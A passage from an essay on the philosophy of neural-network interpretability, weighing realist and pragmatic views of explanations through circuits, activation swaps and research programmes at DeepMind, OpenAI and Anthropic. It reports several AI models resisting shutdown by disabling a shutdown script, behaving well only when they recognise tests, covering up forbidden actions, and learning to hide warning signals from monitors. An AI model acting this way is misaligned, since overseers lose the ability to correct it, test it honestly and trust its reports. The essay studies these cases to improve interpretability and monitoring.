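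A realist can answer that virtues indicate truth only when other things are equal, and that they matter for claims that go beyond the data, which the trace never does. Simplicity may also be a sign of truth for networks in particular. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that networks learn simple patterns before complex ones, so a simple account of what a network has learned may be more likely to be right. This argument is weaker for the parts that carry out the computation, because a preference for simplicity favours accounts that leave out spare paths.

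Fruitfulness and unification have a better record. In the dispute about shuffles, the account that unified the two earlier ones also explained more and led to stronger proofs. But researchers could check what it added, so its success is ordinary evidence. When rival explanations make the same predictions, it is much less clear that a virtue like unification adds anything except convenience.

### Realism about less

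Some philosophers defend a more modest realism. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern really exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. This standard doesn't depend on anyone noticing the pattern, but it allows several patterns in the same data.

Suppose a network gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, which take 1,000 bits to list. One explanation takes 50 bits to state but gets 100 answers wrong, and specifying which ones takes about 470 more bits. Another takes 350 bits to state but gets only 25 wrong, and specifying those takes about 170 more. Each needs about 520 bits in total, less than the full list takes, so both describe real patterns. Dennett thought that in such cases there may be no deeper fact that makes one description right and the other wrong.

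This view excludes a look-up table like the one we used to fit an arbitrary algorithm to the XOR network, because writing it down takes at least as much space as the data. The argument from generalisation also supports this view better than it supports uniqueness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility, and showing that data can be compressed doesn't show that there is only one good way to compress it.

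Structural realists look instead for what successive or competing theories have in common. In 1989, John Worrall gave the example of Augustin Fresnel's theory of light. Fresnel wrongly thought that light was a vibration in a substance that filled space, but his equations for reflection and refraction survived in James Clerk Maxwell's later theory. Worrall concluded that we should believe a theory's claims about structure and be more cautious about its claims about what has that structure. The shuffle dispute fits this view well, because the new account kept the patterns that both earlier groups had found in individual units.

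When several competing circuits fit, a structural realist would believe only what they all have in common. This has the same weakness as Kyle Stanford's advice to remove extra claims, because the rival circuits in GPT-2 share so few parts. The structural realist has to hope that the circuits share something more abstract, such as the steps they carry out.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for structural realism in 1928. The bare claim that some relations with a certain structure exist among a set of things is almost empty, because we can nearly always define relations that fit. Sutter and colleagues' theorem raises the same problem for networks. A structural realist therefore has to restrict which relations count, for instance to causal ones that a simple map can recover.

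*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* defines shared structure precisely enough to test for it. A network implements an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes it, and two interpretations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement both. We can then ask whether two networks share an interpretation without saying what it is.

The test needs variants of each network that keep the same interpretation. The researchers make them by changing or removing components outside the circuit, which shouldn't affect how the network does the task. They then check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear map converts one set into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. The score,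 called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds and s is how many of the 2n comparisons found a network closer to its own variant.

With 100 rounds, 100 such results out of 200 give a congruity of 1, and 200 out of 200 give 0. On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 within one of the two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and 0.92 within the other. Between the families it averaged only 0.13, which corresponds to 187 such results out of 200. This agrees with the earlier finding that the two families use different circuits. The test also rated Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters as equivalent, so researchers could study the small one to learn about the large one.

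This gives a realist a way to establish that two networks work alike before anyone has found the right description. It also groups together some rival explanations that differ only in wording. On the four ordinary XOR inputs, the total is OR + AND and the excess over 1 is AND, so a linear comparison can't distinguish a network that stores the total and the excess from one that stores OR and AND. It can distinguish both from a network that stores "only a" and "only b".

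The test still depends on the researchers' choices. They need to know a circuit to decide which components they can safely change, and if several circuits fit, the variants depend on which one they pick. They also chose the linear measure of similarity. The paper uses the term "interpretations" rather than "algorithms" because its definition of equivalence gives absurd results unless someone first chooses a level of abstraction.

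## The case for judging explanations by their usefulness

Researchers usually choose a level of abstraction that suits their goals. Pragmatists would make this explicit and judge explanations by their uses. But people call several different claims "pragmatic", and accepting one doesn't require accepting the others.

### Priorities, standards and truth

The mildest claim is that researchers should prioritize problems where success would matter and where they can measure their progress. A stronger claim is that a good explanation is one that lets us predict what a network will do and change it in the ways we intend. The most radical claim is that once we know everything an explanation lets us predict and do, there is no further fact about whether it is true.

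A realist can easily accept the claim about priorities, and can accept much of the claim about standards by treating prediction and control as evidence of truth. Similarly, a doctor can treat the most dangerous curable diseases first, and judge a diagnosis by whether the treatment works, while still believing that the patient has one particular disease.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team defends the claim about priorities. Williams and colleagues hold something like the claim about standards when they judge ways of dividing up a network by their usefulness. Few interpretability researchers defend the claim about truth, which is closer to the philosophy of William James and John Dewey. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes James and Dewey as judging ideas by their practical consequences rather than by their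 correspondence to an abstract truth. Even van Fraassen doesn't go this far, since he thinks theories about unobservable things are still true or false. Joshi and colleagues think interpretability researchers tend to err in the other direction, claiming that a model has some concept when they have shown only that a probe can predict a label.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, rejects the claim that truth is just usefulness. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wants insights that are both true and useful, and treats these as separate requirements. He argues that researchers need objective tasks because they can easily fool themselves about what is true, and that the tasks have to track something important because a true insight may be useless. If truth were just usefulness, every true insight would be useful.

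### A team that stopped reverse-engineering

Nanda had earlier worked out how small transformers use waves to add numbers, which is still one of the field's best examples of complete reverse-engineering. In December 2025, his team announced that it was no longer trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that near-complete understanding of large models seemed very distant, but partial understanding had already been useful. They suspect that a network's main behaviour comes from some legible structure, but that its performance also depends on a long tail of messy heuristics, on which researchers had made little progress.

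Models had also become capable enough to show some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers, so people could study it directly instead of guessing from toy examples. The team thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, may arrive fairly soon, which would leave less time for research that might only be useful eventually.

The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders was another reason. In early 2024, it worked on improving how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few active latents, but nobody could say how much a better score mattered. The team learned much more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built on a few latents to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things.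 However, they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal representation of whether the model knows facts about a given person.

The DeepMind team therefore recommends that researchers choose a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well, and then a proxy task, which is an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy is good if succeeding at it would convince the researcher that the goal was closer. Researchers can also start from curiosity, but the team suggests that they set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms they have found something. This task can be as simple as correctly predicting what an intervention will do.

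Researchers should try the simplest methods first on any task. The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in 0% of its existing alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, so its good behaviour in them meant little. Anthropic's researchers computed a vector by subtracting the model's activations on a prompt about talking to a real user from those on a prompt about being tested. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although years of work on them had aimed partly at finding cleaner directions for this kind of purpose.

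The DeepMind team also studied why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would be switched off when it asked for the next one. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they added that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They stopped there, without examining its activations. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification, so the explanation may not cover every model.

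These cases are good evidence for the claim about priorities, and for trying simple methods first. They don't support the claim about truth, because the results matter only if certain explanations are true. With Sonnet, the vector might have removed the model's awareness of being tested, or it might have carried some concept related to misbehaviour and so caused the misbehaviour itself. Both explanations predict a rise from 0% to 8%, but only the first means that the original tests missed something. The DeepMind team mentions the second possibility and doesn't think it happened, but recommends checking for it. Similarly, the point of the shutdown study was to find out whether the model was confused or really trying to avoid being switched off.

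### What full understanding would add

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, responded in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) by defending "ambitious" interpretability, the attempt to fully understand how neural networks work. One of Gao's two reasons is that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to see what is going on when several hypotheses fit a model's outward behaviour, for instance when we want to know if it is secretly scheming. Similarly, print statements give programmers a few confusing clues at a time, whereas a proper debugger quickly exposes assumptions they didn't know they were making.

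The other reason is that future AI will probably be very different from today's models, so safety methods that work now may stop working. We can expect some warning of this only if we understand why the methods work.

Gao and Nanda both appeal to usefulness. They disagree about which research will prove useful, and when, but neither says that truth is unimportant or that only truth matters. Treating them as representatives of realism and pragmatism about explanations would therefore be a mistake.

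Gao also denies that only pragmatists can measure their progress, and describes two tests. One uses a written description of a feature to predict its activations, then checks whether the model still performs well when the predictions replace the real values. Tigges and colleagues later ran a version of this test on neurons.

The other tests whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Causal scrubbing, a strict version of this test, replaces activations with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, the OR/AND explanation of XOR treats (0, 1) and (1, 0) as equivalent. Every existing technique scores zero by the strongest metrics that Gao and others can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, though a sceptic could conclude that the goal is out of reach.

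Gao's main example of progress starts from a circuit for indirect object identification that researchers found in 2022. It had over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLP blocks unexplained. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the two results aren't fully comparable, because the newer circuits come from models that the team trained from scratch with most of their weights fixed at zero. The team's paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, concedes that such models are extremely expensive to train and that the method will probably never produce a frontier model. Its main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size.

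A simple circuit also may not be the only one. A strict test of necessity helps, because if a network has two redundant paths, neither is necessary, so neither would pass as the full explanation. Training a model to be sparse gives us a network that is easier to explain, but we still have to choose between the explanations that fit it.

One reader of Gao's essay objected that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in their head. The reader added that even if the aim is only to answer particular questions, a perfect answer still requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model. If rough but robust answers are enough, the reader saw no reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic. Another reader thought partial methods are limited because training a model against a warning signal teaches it to hide the signal, and that deeper understanding could make hiding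 it harder. This seems to me the better argument for continuing with ambitious work, but nobody has yet shown that full understanding would have this effect.

### The two programmes in late 2026

Anthropic used to be the main home of ambitious interpretability. In 2023, an essay in its Transformer Circuits Thread described the study of mechanisms as an "epistemic foundation", because statements about small enough circuits become mathematical questions that researchers can settle. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term plan to break models down into components and describe how they interact. The team now favours work that could affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research on how models think at other levels of abstraction.

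Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Researchers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things.

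An investigation of this kind is useful only if it identifies the true cause. A model that attacked a system because it thought the task was an exercise needs a different remedy from one that knew the target was real. The shift at Anthropic therefore supports the claim about priorities, and it also makes the truth of some explanations more important than before.

Ambitious work has continued, some of it at Anthropic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still hope to read a network as we read a computer program. They study a one-layer transformer to find out which weights are useful and which are irrelevant or harmful side effects of packing many features into a small space. Cammarata is more optimistic about large models and wants AI agents to run large-scale experiments on those models' neurons and circuits. *Understanding AI from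 the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six research orientations and includes the fidelity of proxy tasks among the open problems.

Some newer tools are hard to place in either programme. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable descriptions, revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected a test without saying so. But the method's developers warn that it may describe structure that isn't in the activations. Its descriptions can therefore give investigators good leads, but they have to be confirmed by other means.

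### A swap that worked through an unused path

An earlier dispute about activation swaps concerned explanations that are useful but not true. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping activations along a direction can change a network's behaviour as predicted, even when the network doesn't normally use that direction to produce the behaviour.

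This can happen in a tiny network with one input, x, and three hidden units. The units h1 and h3 both copy x, h2 is always 0, and the output is 2 × h2 + h3. The network therefore outputs x entirely through h3. The output does not depend on h1. Changing h2 would change the output, but h2 never varies.

Suppose a researcher proposes that the network stores x along the direction h1 + h2. To test this, we run the network on a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, then replace the base run's value of h1 + h2 with the source run's value, keeping h1 − h2 and h3 unchanged.

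| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Base with h1 + h2 swapped in | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Base with h1 and h2 both swapped in | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The swap changes the output from 1 to 3, just as it would if the network stored x along this direction. Swaps between any other base and source also match this prediction, so the explanation has an IIA of 1. But the swap works by pushing h2 to a value it never takes on ordinary inputs. If we swap in both units completely, the output doesn't change.

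Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in real models. In GPT-2 small, swapping along a direction in one MLP block influenced which name the model gave in indirect object identification, although earlier work had traced this information through attention heads. They also found such directions for factual recall, which helped to explain why researchers had been able to edit a fact in layers where other tests suggested that the model didn't store it. Swaps along directions can still work as they should, and they showed one such case in the same name task, where they used earlier analysis of the circuit to decide where to look. They asked for that sort of additional evidence in general.

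In *A Reply to Makelov et al.* (January 2024), Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because perfectly sensible explanations meet it. A network that adds two numbers, a and b, can illustrate the problem. If h1 holds a, h2 holds b and the output is h1 + h2, then "h1 holds a" is plainly correct. But if we test it only on pairs that add up to 10, h1 meets the definition of an illusion. This is because any change to h1 combines a change in h1 − h2, which never affects the output, with a change in h1 + h2, a sum that is 10 for every test pair. Yet if we take (3, 7) as the base and swap in h1 from (6, 4), the output is 13, the correct sum of 6 and 7.

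They also argued that the illusions in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but they credited the paper with moving the field forward.

Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to describe the route a network ordinarily takes to its answer. By this standard, a successful intervention can mislead, so researchers also need evidence about the network's normal operation. But what counts as ordinary depends on a choice of inputs, as the adding network shows. Wu, Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation by whether interventions on the variables it names have the effects it predicts. This standard fits Geiger's account of causal abstraction, and it doesn't require the claim about truth, because whether the effects match the predictions is a fact about the network. But in the network with three hidden units, an explanation can fully meet this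 standard while leaving out h3, the only unit the network needs.

That explanation is good enough for controlling the output or reading x from the activations, since h1 + h2 works for both. But it doesn't predict what happens when we delete parts of the network. Removing h1 and h2 leaves the output correct, while removing h3 makes it 0 for every input. Further training could also change h1 to anything without affecting the network's answers, since nothing downstream uses h1. Both reading and controlling x through h1 + h2 would then stop working without warning.

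A pragmatist can therefore agree with Makelov and colleagues by counting deletion and further training among the uses that matter. This may be why Nanda could co-write the 2023 paper and still lead the pragmatic programme two years later.

### Success on the test and success afterwards

The three-unit network is an example of a general problem with judging explanations by their usefulness. Two explanations can be equally useful on every test we have run and still differ in usefulness on a new case. Suppose a company wants to detect when a model is deceiving its users. In all its test cases, the model deceives someone exactly when it also writes an admission, such as "I should lie now". A monitor that detects deception and a monitor that detects admissions both score 100%, so the tests give no reason to prefer either. When a later model deceives users without admitting it, only the first monitor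 detects the deception.

Joshi and colleagues think researchers should deal with this by borrowing from causal inference. They should first state the exact quantity they want to know, called the estimand, and then ask whether the evidence identifies it, meaning that it rules out the other possible answers. For the monitors, this means finding cases where deception occurs without an admission, or an admission without deception. If no such cases are available, researchers at least know which assumption they are relying on and what will go wrong if it fails.

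They cite several studies in which methods that passed one test failed under other conditions. Edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when people rephrased the question, steering vectors became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and probes failed when the data changed. In another study, a probe identified parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but removing the information that such probes use hardly affected BERT's ability to predict words, so the probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how BERT used that information.

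Researchers also tend to describe their results in language that goes beyond the evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods supported, for example when authors changed some activations and then referred to "the circuit" for a behaviour. The exact share depends on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", so it matters less than the fact that the pattern is common.

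They disagree with the DeepMind team, arguing that proxy tasks still require identification. Success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations under which a model would pass the proxy but fail at the goal. Their example is that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders do badly on unfamiliar data. They attribute this to training data that didn't determine which features should generalise.

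Pragmatists can reply that if an explanation might fail on unfamiliar inputs, researchers should test it on some. The DeepMind team recommends this, and warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark but fail against real deception. Both sides cite the same study of sparse autoencoders, and three of its authors signed the DeepMind post. The DeepMind team says the study shows that proxy tasks work, because a practical test exposed a weakness that years of better reconstruction scores might have hidden. Joshi and colleagues say that identification would have made the failure predictable, but they admit that nobody has yet shown that their framework can predict such failures.

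Practical testing has the better record so far, but it can't cover the inputs we care about that don't exist yet. The DeepMind team wants its methods to work on future models, and researchers can't test a monitor on the deceptions of a model that nobody has built. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic programme, criticises it for not explaining how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal. Regularly asking how the proxy could go wrong helps only with the failures that someone thinks of. For other failures, researchers need some reason to expect an explanation to carry over to new cases, and knowing how the network produces the behaviour is one of the few reasons available.

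Proxy tasks may also discourage the research that would supply such reasons. Looking inside a model usually takes more work than prompting it, so if researchers compare only scores, they will drop a method that teaches them something about the network but doesn't beat a good prompt. The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The DeepMind team admits that this test was imperfect, because the investigators' data included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a clever search could find the answer. It also accepts that open-ended, curiosity-driven research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and wants some of the field to keep doing it.

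None of this requires a single true explanation. Joshi and colleagues say that identification picks out a class of explanations that no available interaction can tell apart, without claiming that it reveals what really exists inside a network. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. How narrow the class has to be depends on the task. Sorting inputs into two groups only requires knowing the relevant activations up to a linear transformation. Steering requires knowing which group of dimensions carries a concept, but not how the concept is arranged within it. Editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires identifying the individual components. Two explanations that divide up the same space differently can therefore both be acceptable for steering, but a researcher who wants to edit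 the model has to find out which one is right.
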